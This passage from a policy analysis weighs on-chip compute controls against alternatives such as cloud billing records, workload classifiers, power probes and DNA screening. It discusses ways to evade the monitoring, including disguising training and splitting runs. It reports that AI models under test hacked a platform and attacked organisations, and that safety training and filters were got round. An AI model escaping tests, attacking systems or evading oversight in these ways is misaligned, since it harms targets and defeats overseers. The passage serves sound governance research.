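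| Speculative | 1 | A concept with no clear way to build it | Training that starts only when several parties sign, limits on connections built into chips |

Every mechanism in the top grade works without any change to the chip. Ansari also rated how well each mechanism suits domestic regulation, a bilateral agreement, a multilateral treaty and voluntary action by industry, and found that the mechanisms a treaty would most need are the least mature. On-chip metering and off-switches suit a treaty well but still require research. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) likewise think the most distinctive advantages of their own chip design are in international governance, where the technical demands are greatest. Physical inspection is an exception, since it also suits a treaty and inspectors already know how to do it.

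Ansari acknowledges that these grades are one author's reading of published work. Chipmakers or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in private. The grades also measure only whether a mechanism exists, so export controls count as deployable even though smugglers evade them. Ansari advises legislators to fund research on the lower-graded mechanisms and not to write laws as if those mechanisms already existed.

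### How a chip would count its own work

On-chip metering would replace a developer's own figure for training compute with one from the hardware. In outline, it would work like this:

1. The manufacturer builds the counter into the chip beside the signing key, where the owner's software cannot change either.
2. At intervals the chip signs its running total of operations, together with its identity and a fresh random number, so that nobody can submit an old reading as a new one.
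3. An auditor checks the signatures and adds up the totals from every chip that worked on the same training run, without counting any work twice.
4. The auditor compares the sum with the developer's declaration or the legal threshold.

Ansari compares three ways to build the counter. The cheapest would adapt counters that the H100 already has for operations, memory use and traffic between chips. Firmware can access these counters, so Ansari considers this the weakest option against a determined evader. Another design, by James Petrie, spreads up to 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with an allowance that runs down as the chip computes. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use at most 400 million of the H100's 80 billion, or 0.5 per cent. Ansari suspects that each block would need more than 40,000 once engineers add proper protection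 against attack.

In the third design, FlexHEG ("flexible hardware-enabled guarantee"), a separate processor in a sealed enclosure checks everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. A single enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but Ansari found no published figure for how much this checking would slow the chip.

Working out which chips' totals to add together may be harder than counting each chip's operations. A training run of 10^25 operations, the European threshold, split evenly across 10,000 chips requires 10^21 operations from each. That takes about 29 days if a chip averages 40 per cent of a top speed of 10^15 operations a second. A chip that answers customers' questions at the same rate for 29 days records the same total. The readings alone therefore don't show which chips belonged to a training run, or whether there was one.

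Researchers hope to fill this gap with proof-of-training. In one version, the chip's firmware regularly stores a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's weights, and inspectors later check the logs from a sample of chips against the developer's account of the run. Nobody has yet shown that such a protocol can be both secure and efficient enough for the largest runs.

Ansari relies on an estimate from *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report for CNAS, that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that deploying them widely enough would take another four years. A programme that began at the start of 2027 would therefore finish between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. In Ansari's scenarios, chip manufacturing stays concentrated enough for governments to impose a common design only until about 2032 or 2036, so a programme that began much later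 could come too late.

The development work shows little sign of urgency. Developers demonstrated an early FlexHEG prototype in November 2024, the same month FlexHEG projects received about $4 million. But *Can hardware save us from software?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, later found no active FlexHEG projects.

### Chips beyond a control's reach

A function built into next year's chips would not affect those already in use. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), from a research group that tracks trends in AI, puts the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of about 15.7 million H100s. If one per cent of that stock escaped the control, the equivalent of 157,000 H100s would remain uncontrolled, more than Barnett's upper figure for training a leading model. Barnett similarly argues that although most of the world's AI computing power sits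 in a few large data centres, a small untracked remainder could still be enough for a forbidden run.

Old chips become less important for training the most advanced models, because the compute behind the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If that growth continues, a cluster that can match the leaders today will supply less than one per cent of a leading run's compute in three years. It will still be able to train today's models, so its falling share does not reduce the risk if those are the models the government fears.

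A control also reaches only chips whose designers comply. China is investing heavily in its chip industry to avoid depending on foreign suppliers, and the assessments Ansari cites differ widely on how far behind it is. Ansari also cites a game-theoretic study by Yoon and colleagues, who found that overly strict export controls can speed up a rival's innovation. An off-switch in American chips would give Chinese buyers another reason to choose domestic ones.

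### Falling compute needs

Every year developers need less compute to reach a given level of ability, because they find better algorithms and training data. The pace matters a great deal for any rule that depends on counting operations, but estimates of it vary widely.

A 2024 study by Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for pre-training, the long first stage of training, fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds a fall of 16- to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025. Its forecast for the following year is about 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50.

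Consider a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today, and suppose the length of the training run stays the same:

| Annual fall in compute needs | Chips after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 5,000 | 2,500 | 1,250 |
| 3-fold | 3,333 | 1,111 | 370 |
| 10-fold | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 20-fold | 500 | 25 | 1 or 2 |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) makes this calculation at the threefold rate and concludes that monitoring must keep expanding, or start out large, to detect training to a given level of ability. A regulator could cope with the rate in the top row for some years by lowering the threshold. At the rates in the bottom two rows, the hardware needed to train a model that takes a full data centre today would fit in an office before metered chips were sold in significant numbers. Even at the threefold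 rate, training that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 24 after five and a half years, the minimum time that on-chip metering needs.

Readers have good reason to distrust all these figures. Developers rarely publish how much compute they use, so each estimate depends on a small set of models, and two unusual ones can distort it. If a model matches one from a month earlier using a fifth of the compute, a naive calculation compounds that saving twelve times. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that its own method, applied carelessly, could produce an annual gain of 5^12, or about 244 million. Epoch AI's author admits that one critic's correction could make a rate in one of his own papers up to nine times slower. The estimates also provide little information about gains in post-training, when developers later teach a model to reason and follow instructions.

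It is also unclear whether a small developer would gain as much from algorithmic progress as a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. Epoch AI reports that the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM in a run of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 gives a factor of more than 20,000. If much of the progress depends on scale in this way, someone with a small hidden cluster would get only a little of the benefit. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, so the largest figure extrapolates across five orders of magnitude.

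Some of the savings also depend on a large model that someone else has trained. In distillation, a small model is trained on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities with about 3 per cent of the training compute. A control that prevented the training of the large model would also prevent the distilled copy, at least for a while.

### Small models and open weights

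A compute threshold rests on the assumption that dangerous models are large. Ansari cites work by Puri showing that models far below the usual thresholds can pose serious risks, but a lower limit would also catch many harmless users. Developers could also get around the threshold by training a large model, never releasing it, and distilling it into a product that falls under the limit. Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model with further training, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used to train the original model.

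The difficulty is greatest with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes free programs that run compressed versions on consumer computers. Gomes also cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues weakened models' safety training by fine-tuning them on as few as ten examples, for under $0.20. No usage meter would flag a job that small. The controls also can't recall copies that have already spread, and Barnett describes verifiably deleting a model's weights as an unsolved problem even when only its developer has had them.

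Gomes nonetheless argues for hardware controls. Chips could limit how much computing they do for anyone who can't prove what is running, while software safeguards, institutions and liability law deal with the rest. This limit might stop a criminal group from running thousands of copies of a model in a data centre. It would not stop someone from running one copy on a gaming card unless the government extended the limit to consumer chips, which would also affect millions of people who have nothing to do with the threat.

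*Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, claims that chips could enforce specific guardrails that pre-empt violations while preserving privacy. This is plausible for a rule such as "run only models on this list", but much less plausible for a rule against harmful use. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for licensing AI agents through chips, leaves judgments about harm to a process outside the chip, because hardware can prove which model ran and how many operations or tool calls it made, but cannot determine whether harm occurred. For example, a request to find the security holes in a program requires the same computation whether it comes from a thief or from the engineer who will fix them.

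Models can also become more capable after training if they run for longer on each problem, which a training threshold doesn't cover. Barnett responds that doing this on a dangerous scale might still require a large cluster, which a regulator could already be monitoring.

### Training spread over many sites

Companies normally train large models in one place because the chips must constantly exchange results. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes newer methods that let groups of chips work alone for longer and communicate up to 500 times less, so an ordinary internet connection may be enough. Epoch AI calculates that without such methods, training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 over home connections would take 5,000 years. Start-ups have already used these methods to train models with billions of parameters, and in one run the participants worked for 38 minutes between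 exchanges.

At the end of 2025, the largest decentralised training runs used about a thousandth of the compute used to train the leading models. Their compute has been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the leading models. At those rates the gap would close in five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that the organisers can assemble enough chips to sustain this growth. Decentralised training also requires more compute, and a run across 10,000 sites might need six times as much as a centralised one.

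A distributed training run can exceed a legal compute threshold without being as large as frontier runs. Epoch AI calculates that Folding@home, which simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, was fast enough at its peak to perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, twice the European threshold.

Distributed training weakens some hardware controls more than others. A cap on connections between chips works only if large training runs need fast links, and better distributed methods remove that need. A meter keeps counting wherever the chip is, but an auditor will find it much harder to add up the totals when they come from dozens of owners in several countries. Ansari cites a RAND calculation that the training of BLOOM, an open language model, could in theory have passed for 58 separate jobs of 10^22 operations each. Each meter reading would be accurate, but the regulator would still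 have to work out that the jobs were part of the same training run.

### Tampering

A chip's owner has physical possession of it and plenty of time to try to defeat its safeguards. Ansari therefore considers different kinds of attacker. Companies that want to avoid fees or reports will mostly look for weaknesses in software, which existing protections can make expensive to exploit. Well-funded criminal groups can also attack the hardware, though only selectively. A state has the laboratories to defeat the protection on an individual chip, but doing so for thousands would be impractical. Ansari worries more that a state could corrupt the design or manufacture of a whole production run. O'Gara and colleagues list protection against such well-resourced attackers as an open problem.

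For this reason Ansari recommends hardware that shows evidence of tampering, on the model of international nuclear inspections, rather than hardware that nobody can break. That standard is sensible for a treaty or a domestic law, where inspectors can visit. It helps much less against a rival state that has obtained chips secretly, because inspectors can't get in to examine them.

### What a partial control could still gain

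Supporters of compute controls can reasonably respond to the figures on falling compute needs by pointing out that the largest developers also benefit from better algorithms. Suppose efficiency improves threefold a year for everyone, while the leader's compute grows fivefold. The leader's effective compute then grows 15-fold a year, while that of a developer stuck with the same chips grows only threefold. The smaller developer needs less compute each year to reach old levels of ability, but still falls further behind. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* supports this with evidence that some improvements do little or nothing at small scale. The most capable systems may therefore continue to need the most compute for a long time.

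How much a hardware control reduces risk by keeping others behind the leading developers depends on whether the danger is relative or absolute. The threat from a rival's military AI depends partly on how it compares with one's own, so keeping it behind has value however fast both sides advance. A model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen is just as dangerous when the leading laboratories have far better models, unless they have also produced a defence.

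Delay has value even against an absolute danger, and the length of the delay from a control can be roughly estimated. Suppose the control limits a developer to a tenth of the compute that a certain ability requires today. If the compute required falls by a factor of *r* each year, the developer reaches that ability after log 10 ÷ log *r* years. This is about two years and one month at a threefold rate, and exactly one year at a tenfold rate. Epoch AI's interval for *r*, from 2 to 50, gives delays from three years and four months down to seven months. The formula assumes that the developer has access to the latest methods and never gets more chips.

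Seven months is a long time for a software company to fix known security holes, but not very long for a government to build vaccine factories. If nobody uses the time, the harm still occurs, and the public has also paid for the control. A regulator who defends a hardware control because it delays the harm should therefore be able to say who will use the time and how. The delay is also most valuable before a dangerous model exists, because limits on training can't stop people from copying a model that has already been trained.

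### A verdict for each aim

Hardware controls are suitable for slowing a rival state, but their contribution would probably be modest. They are suitable because the aim is only to delay the rival, and a state can keep a relative advantage even as AI systems come to need less compute. A function in the chip could make diverted chips easier to trace or, in stricter designs, less useful to whoever obtains them. It would not affect chips the rival already has or makes itself, and the more a control relies on disabling chips, the more it encourages the rival to make its own. A government could reasonably adopt such a control as a supplement to export controls, but could not reasonably claim that it would prevent a determined state from developing advanced AI.

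Whether a hardware control would reduce the risk of undeclared training depends on who is hiding the run. Metering is a promising way to check large domestic companies, which buy new chips openly and have a lot to lose from a false declaration, provided that proof-of-training or ordinary records can show which chips worked together. But a law that required metering today would fail the suitability test, because no chip on the market could comply. The case for hardware controls between rival states is unproven. A treaty would require the highest assurance from mechanisms that nobody has tested against a state, and inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller clusters as training came to need less compute.

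Controls built into chips are a poor way to stop people from misusing an existing model. They might limit very large operations in data centres with new chips, but they would do almost nothing to stop someone from running a downloaded model on a few ordinary processors. Even if every processor had these controls, the chips still could not distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A government that justifies a hardware control by citing misuse should have to specify the misuse and show that it requires a data centre.

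## Ways to monitor AI computing without controls in the chip

Even a usage meter that worked perfectly could fail the third question of a proportionality test, because a government may be able to get the same information from cloud providers, sales records or electricity meters. This section compares these substitutes against a single aim, detecting a large undeclared training run. A run is large if it exceeds a legal threshold, such as the European 10^25 operations, and undeclared if the developer had a duty to report it and did not. Liability law may discourage such runs but does not detect them.

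*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Most estimates count only the final pre-training run, while the EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. A regulator has to decide what to count before comparing ways to detect a violation.

### When an alternative defeats a control

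On a strict definition, a control is unnecessary only if an available alternative is less restrictive and at least as effective. All other comparisons belong to the balancing stage of the proportionality test. Restrictiveness is also hard to compare, since a registry burdens every chip owner slightly, while inspections burden a few companies heavily.

The definition does not specify how close two methods' results must be to count as "equally effective". Suppose that in a trial with 50 planted undeclared runs for each method, meters found 45 and audits found 40. This difference could easily be due to chance. A regulator should therefore decide before the trial what difference would matter, given the harm that one missed run could do.

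Alternatives may also work better in combination. If a reward scheme for whistleblowers uncovered half of the runs that the audits missed, the two together would catch nine in ten, the same as the meter. This assumes that the two fail for unrelated reasons, which is optimistic, because a company that can deceive its auditors may also be good at keeping its staff quiet. Burdens also add up, so several mild measures may together restrict people more than one strong measure. But the meter has to be combined with other measures too, because an auditor needs other records to show which chips worked on the same run. The fair comparison is therefore between packages of measures.

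The remaining question is whether an alternative must already exist. Trade tribunals disregard theoretical options, but on-chip metering is also at least five and a half years away. Comparing the monitoring software of 2026 with the chips of 2032 favors the chips from the start, so the alternatives should get the same time and money for development.

### Billing and usage records

Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, already record the number and type of chips each customer uses, and for how long. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), another paper that Heim co-wrote, rates this kind of record-keeping as highly feasible and describes billing data as very difficult for a customer to falsify.

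A provider can calculate the most compute a customer could have used by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed and the length of the rental. A customer with 1,500 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second can perform at most 7.8 × 10^24 operations in 60 days, so the provider can rule out a run above the European threshold without looking at the customer's work. With 4,000 chips the maximum is 2.1 × 10^25, but at a realistic 40 per cent of top speed the customer would perform only 8.3 × 10^24. In that case, the billing records only justify a closer look at whether the customer crossed the threshold.

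Providers already keep these records, so the burden on them is light, but customers may not want a government to know how much compute they buy. The records don't cover chips that a developer owns, and they can miss a customer who splits a run across providers. If a customer rented 1,500 chips from each of three providers, each rental would fall below the threshold, but together they would allow 2.3 × 10^25 operations. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for providers to keep a running total for each customer, with warnings at set fractions of the threshold. To catch a split run, somebody would have to add up the totals across providers and know that the three customers were the same.

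### Identity checks on large customers

Several researchers want cloud providers to know who is renting very large numbers of chips, as banks have to know who their clients are. The provider would find out who ultimately owns the customer, who runs it and what it wants the chips for. The US Commerce Department proposed a similar rule for foreign customers in early 2024.

Cloud customers can falsify names, addresses and internet locations. *Governing Through the Cloud* therefore suggests borrowing "enhanced due diligence" from the financial sector, where a bank may commission an intelligence report on a risky client. Checking every customer this way would cost too much, but few rent enough chips to train a leading model. The checks delay honest customers, especially foreign ones if the rule singles them out. They reveal who is behind a rental but not what the chips are doing, and a well-funded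 developer can still rent through a company with a clean record.

### Workload classification

A provider can also infer what chips are doing from readings such as power draw, temperature and memory use. Training produces a recognisable pattern in these readings because it repeats the same steps of processing a batch of data, calculating how each weight should change and updating the weights. Software that has learned this pattern from labelled examples can flag a job as probable training without access to the code or the data.

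Policy papers often cite 95 per cent accuracy for this technique. The figure comes from *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022), which used sensor readings from 3,430 jobs on an MIT supercomputer, published in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022). Every job was AI training. The data covered 26 variants of neural network from ten families, and the software had to work out which kind each job involved. Ansari describes the result as 95 per cent accuracy in identifying AI training across ten model architectures, but the study did not test whether the software could tell training apart from other work, such as a chatbot service or a weather simulation. The chips were Nvidia V100s, which are now several generations old, and neither team tested the method on jobs that someone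 was trying to disguise.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed resistance to disguise as an unsolved problem in classifying computing workloads, and in April 2026 Ansari still knew of no systematic tests of it. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) reported such tests two months later in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine types of Nvidia chip and recorded nine built-in readings once a second. Their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. Over five rounds, they repeatedly devised ways to disguise training and retrained the software to detect them. The software reliably caught disguises it had been retrained on and averaged 95 per cent accuracy on unfamiliar ones. It did worst on new disguises devised by studying the software itself, catching between 43 and 87 per cent of them.

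These results are much better evidence than the 2022 figure, but the largest experiments used eight chips in one server, and a leading training run uses tens of thousands. Rahman, like Barnett, works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to restrict large training runs. The code is public, so sceptics can try to beat the detector.

False alarms may be a bigger obstacle than disguise in an ordinary cloud, where most customers have nothing to hide. *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Rahman and Tajdari's software wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of non-training work as training. If a provider hosts 1,000 large jobs and ten of them are training runs, the software would flag those ten and about 30 others, so three in four flags would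 be wrong. A provider that watched each job for weeks could probably do better, since the 3 per cent figure comes from 30-second samples. Even so, a flag is better used as a reason to question the customer than as grounds for a penalty.

The burden on customers is small because the readings don't expose a model's weights or training data, and collecting them does not measurably slow their computing.

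### Chip registries and inspections

Cloud monitoring does not cover chips that developers own, but a registry would. It would list the owner and location of every AI chip by serial number, and owners would report each sale or move. The registry would show where enough chips for a large training run had accumulated, but not what they were being used for.

A registry of AI chips would mostly mean paperwork for owners. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider information about who owns chips less sensitive than information about how they are used, because a list of chips contains no trade secrets. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. But a registry has to be very nearly complete, since one per cent of the world's AI chips could be enough to train a leading model. The obvious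 gaps are smuggled chips and chips sold before the registry began.

Inspectors can count the chips in a building and compare serial numbers with the registry. A visit takes up the company's staff time and exposes its premises to outsiders, though it affects only the sites that inspectors choose. Inspectors can't tell from the racks whether the machines are training a model or answering customers' questions. They are also unlikely to visit during a particular training run. A run of 10^25 operations takes about 29 days on 10,000 chips, and four surprise visits on random days of the year have only a 28 per cent chance of coinciding with it at least once. Inspectors therefore depend on the company's own logs of what the chips did earlier.

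### Power monitoring

Electricity use is harder to conceal, and utilities already measure it. Ansari reports that training the language model BLOOM took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. In a data centre that draws 100 megawatts, a run of that size would be indistinguishable from ordinary variation in power use. A run on 10,000 chips, at perhaps 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling, would draw 14 megawatts and be hard to overlook. But a climate model running on the same chips would draw about as much. Ansari found no published false-positive rates for detecting training through power monitoring.

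Measurements taken close to the chip reveal much more. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) attached a current probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second. Their software used five-second recordings to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on previously unseen models. Weight updates were particularly easy to recognise.

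*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a detector that checks only whether the current fits the work the operator has declared. It was built without examples of training runs or disguised workloads. This would suit a regulator, who cannot collect an example of every possible disguise.

The owner can't falsify an outside probe's readings through the chip's software. However, somebody has to fit probes to the machines, or to a random sample of them, and guard them against interference. A probe can also reveal private information about what the chip is running. Rahman and Tajdari cite work by Maia and colleagues, who inferred the structure of a neural network from the magnetic field around a chip's power cables.

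### Software and firmware attestation

When the suspect controls the machine, its readings are only as reliable as their protection against forgery. Rahman and Tajdari set three conditions for trusting such readings: the owner cannot alter them at the source, the chip signs them before they leave it, and the monitoring software can prove that nobody has replaced it. Attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about the software it is running, could meet the last condition and help with the others.

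O'Gara and colleagues think a firmware update may be enough for some functions. Where it is, chips already in use could produce the evidence, and their owners would lose no computing power. This kind of attestation still relies on a function in the chip, so it is a milder hardware control. But if updated firmware could sign a count of operations as reliably as a purpose-built meter, a duty to build the meter, which is a harsher control, would be unnecessary.

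It is uncertain whether such monitoring would work as reliably as controls in the chip. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this type. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high official certification. Manufacturers can fix some of these flaws with an update, but rarely those in the silicon.

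### Three settings

How well the substitutes work depends on who controls the evidence.

| Substitute | Cooperative domestic cloud | Company's own data centre | Distrustful rival state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing and usage records | Held by a provider with no stake in the run | Held by the company under suspicion | Available only if the rival hands them over |
| Identity checks | Useful against split runs | Little use, since the owner is known | Little use |
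| Workload classification | Customer can disguise the work but not alter the readings | Company can alter the readings unless hardware protects them | Rival can alter the readings and perhaps the chips |
| Chip registry | Confirms the provider's stock | Shows which companies own enough chips | Misses chips that the rival makes or hides |
| Inspections | Seldom needed | Backed by courts and fines | Possible only by agreement |
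| Power monitoring | Provider already has the data | Needs probes that the regulator controls | Needs probes that both sides trust |
| Attestation | Adds little | Protects readings from the owner | Depends on trust in the chip's designer |

A control built into the chip is hardest to justify in the cloud, where the provider owns the building and the machines. A meter in the chip would mostly duplicate the provider's billing data. Records, identity checks and workload classification together restrict customers very little, and there is no evidence that a meter would catch more runs, so the meter fails the necessity test.

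This conclusion is weaker when the provider also develops AI models. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that the rules should still apply when a technology company calls its own training "internal" use. But a company such as Google, which rents out chips and also trains its own models on them, has the same motive as any other developer to keep misleading records. Some large customers also rent whole machines and install their own operating systems, so the provider has only billing records and measurements taken from outside the machine.

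The case for hardware controls is stronger in a company's own data centre, because the company can rewrite its logs. But a domestic company is subject to search warrants, and its employees may report violations. Tax authorities, who have a similar problem with shops that keep their own books, rely heavily on audits, though Italy and some other countries also require cash registers with protected memory. Whether sealed equipment is necessary depends on how much cheating the audits miss, and nobody has that figure for training runs. A duty to build new meters into chips will be hard to defend until a trial with planted test runs shows that current probes and signed firmware miss too many of them.

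### Verification between rivals

A rival state can order its companies to falsify their records and can delay inspectors. This is a strong argument for equipment that nobody can tamper with unnoticed, but the equipment need not be inside the AI chip. Baker and colleagues find that the security problems are most severe for functions inside the chip. The inspecting state may not trust the company that designed the chip or the factory that made it. Replacing four million H100s because of a flaw in the silicon would cost about $120 billion.

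Some researchers propose separate devices that both states in an agreement can examine. A network tap would copy a random sample of the data that passes between chips, and sensors would measure the chips' power use. Both states would agree on a simple published design, take apart random samples of the devices and limit what the devices could transmit. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway on the connection between a data centre and the outside world, which would record the traffic so that it could be checked later.

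Inspectors would then test whether the declared work accounts for what the devices recorded. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a method in which the operator reports enough detail for inspectors to repeat parts of the work in a data centre that both sides trust. If the results match and the declared work accounts for nearly all of the chips' time, too little time was left for a large hidden run at that site.

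These proposals weaken the case for using an on-chip meter between rivals, but they don't yet refute it. Baker and colleagues expect that both on-chip and off-chip methods will be open to circumvention until much more research is done, and they think on-chip functions could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. Outside devices also may not be less restrictive, because traffic between chips can include a model's weights and repeating the work requires access to the code, whereas a meter need reveal only a signed total. A state would still have one good reason to prefer an outside device, because it can unplug the device if the agreement collapses.

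Neither a meter nor a tap would find an undeclared data centre. Baker and colleagues argue that a verification system is roughly as strong as its weakest part, because a state that intends to cheat will look for it. Suppose monitoring catches 90 per cent of undeclared runs at known sites, while intelligence work uncovers 30 per cent of those at hidden ones. The state would build a hidden site, and its chance of being caught would still be 30 per cent even if a meter raised the first figure to 99 per cent. A licence requirement could make a hidden site useless if it covered all the chips there, but such enforcement restricts owners far more than detection does.

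The claim that built-in controls are easiest to justify between rivals is therefore only partly true. The substitutes that make a meter unnecessary in the cloud fail between rivals, so the meter would probably be justified under the third question. But that is largely because the outside devices are as untested as the meter itself, and governments that want evidence both sides will believe have good reason to test those devices first.

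## Ways to reduce the risk by regulating developers, users and harms

Billing records, inspections and power sensors, like usage meters, are ways to find large training runs. Other policies reduce the danger from AI without looking for training runs. For example, a company that makes DNA to order can refuse to produce part of a deadly virus, whichever AI model the customer consulted. Whether such a policy is "equally effective" depends on how the government describes its aim. Screening DNA orders may do more than any chip could to prevent deaths from an engineered virus, but if the stated aim is to find undeclared training runs, screening doesn't help and so can't show that a hardware control is unnecessary. An official who describes the aim this narrowly rules out most alternatives before the test begins.

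### The Misuse Chain

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) sorts policies by the stage of misuse they target. In what it calls the Misuse Chain, someone acquires the capabilities for a harmful act, which include an AI model and usually other things, such as chemicals or social media accounts. The act then causes harm, and society responds. A government can limit capabilities, mitigate harm or respond to it.

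In spear phishing, for example, a fraudster tries to trick one person with a message tailored to them. The company that provides the language model can limit capabilities by closing accounts that keep producing such messages. Hardware controls also act at this first stage. The victim's email filter can then mitigate harm by blocking the message, and the police can prosecute if the fraud succeeds.

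Anderljung and Hazell generally expect later measures to be better targeted, because the people who apply them know more about what happened. A bank that sees money leaving an account knows more about a suspected fraud than the company whose model wrote the message. The case for limiting capabilities is stronger when later measures don't work well enough, when the harm is very large, or when the limit hardly affects legitimate use. They give the example of nuclear weapons, which governments try to keep from spreading because defence is difficult and retaliation risks escalation. They explain American controls on chip exports to China similarly, since the United States probably can't intervene later against misuse by the Chinese government.

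The paper defines misuse as intentional, but the incidents that most worried regulators in 2026 were accidents. In July, OpenAI revealed that models it was testing had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had attacked three organisations during tests, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Punishing people who misuse AI would not have prevented either incident, but rules for developers might have.

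Because the stages multiply together, the value of one measure depends on the others. Suppose criminals make 100 attempts a year at some attack, one in 100 succeeds, and each success costs $1 billion. The expected loss is $1 billion a year. A hardware control that prevents 20 attempts would save $200 million, and a defence that halves the success rate would save $500 million. With both, the expected loss is $400 million, so adding the hardware control to the defence saves only $100 million. Real attackers adapt, and nobody has reliable figures for the rarest and worst attacks, but the example shows why a regulator should assess a hardware control on the assumption that reasonable defences already exist.

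### Limiting access to models

A developer can let people use a model over the internet without giving them its weights. This arrangement, called structured access, lets the developer filter requests and answers, keep logs, check who its customers are and close accounts. The logs can also help the police trace an attacker.

Anderljung and Hazell describe a case in which structured access might have helped. MegaSyn is a drug-discovery program that normally penalizes toxic molecules. In 2021, two researchers reversed that setting and ran it for a few hours on a 2015 MacBook. It generated more than 40,000 toxins, some of which it predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. If such a program ran only on its developer's servers, the developer could block the most toxic results and make exceptions for approved researchers. A control on data-centre chips would have made no difference, because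 the researchers used a laptop.

Structured access has limits too. The researchers built MegaSyn from public data and software, so a capable chemist could build something similar. Filters also block some harmless requests and allow some harmful ones. The image generator DALL-E 2 would not produce a picture of Joe Biden in a funny hat, but users could get around its ban on gore by asking for a horse lying in a puddle of red liquid. A filter is of little use once people have the model itself. In early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, users could disable the safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

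A government that wants structured access to work for the most dangerous models may therefore have to stop developers from publishing their weights. Gomes argues that this could move the risk elsewhere, because users would turn to foreign providers or unapproved tools. The paper cites a 2025 survey in which 69 per cent of cybersecurity leaders suspected, or had evidence, that employees were using prohibited AI tools. But the behaviour of office workers who want a convenient chatbot is weak evidence of how terrorists would respond. A stronger objection is that many poorer countries get access to advanced AI mainly through open weights, since only 30 countries host public cloud regions with graphics processors. Filters and identity checks are less restrictive than a licence built into the chip, but a ban on open weights might well be more restrictive.

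### Screening orders for DNA and chemicals

Someone who wants to release a virus or a nerve agent needs materials as well as instructions. For toxins, Anderljung and Hazell think controls on materials probably matter more than controls on AI. The Chemical Weapons Convention already restricts many ingredients of chemical weapons, and companies that make chemicals to order could screen orders and report suspicious customers.

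DNA synthesis companies make DNA from sequences that customers submit. Some screen orders with software that compares each sequence with the genes of known pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a match, staff check whether the customer has a legitimate reason for the order. Most customers hardly notice the screening, and it does not affect the owners of AI chips.

A buyer can try to evade screening by splitting an order between companies or by making the DNA on a benchtop machine in their own laboratory. AI can also help disguise an order. In a study led by Microsoft, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used AI to redesign dangerous proteins so that their DNA looked unfamiliar. Screening software missed many of the designs at first. After its makers updated it, it caught about 97 per cent of those most likely to work. The team did all of this on computers and never made the proteins.

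Screening of synthetic DNA orders is still patchy. Members of an industry consortium have screened orders voluntarily since 2009. A 2024 US framework told researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen, but in May 2025 a presidential order instructed officials to revise or replace it. Neither step bound companies that sell to private buyers. A law covering every company and every benchtop DNA synthesis machine would be a serious alternative to hardware controls for preventing biological attacks by individuals, but it would do little against a state with its own laboratories.

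### Testing and auditing developers

Some ways to reduce the risk place no restrictions on chip owners. Before releasing a model, a developer can run tests, called evaluations, to see whether it helps people make weapons or break into computers. Outside auditors can check whether the tests were sound and whether the company follows its own safety rules. If developers must report incidents, officials can also learn of failures that the tests missed.

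The main weakness of audits is that testers find only the dangers they think to look for. Anderljung and Hazell warn that even a developer's own assessment will not be comprehensive, because nobody can foresee every use of a general model. Audits also cannot cover developers whom officials cannot identify.

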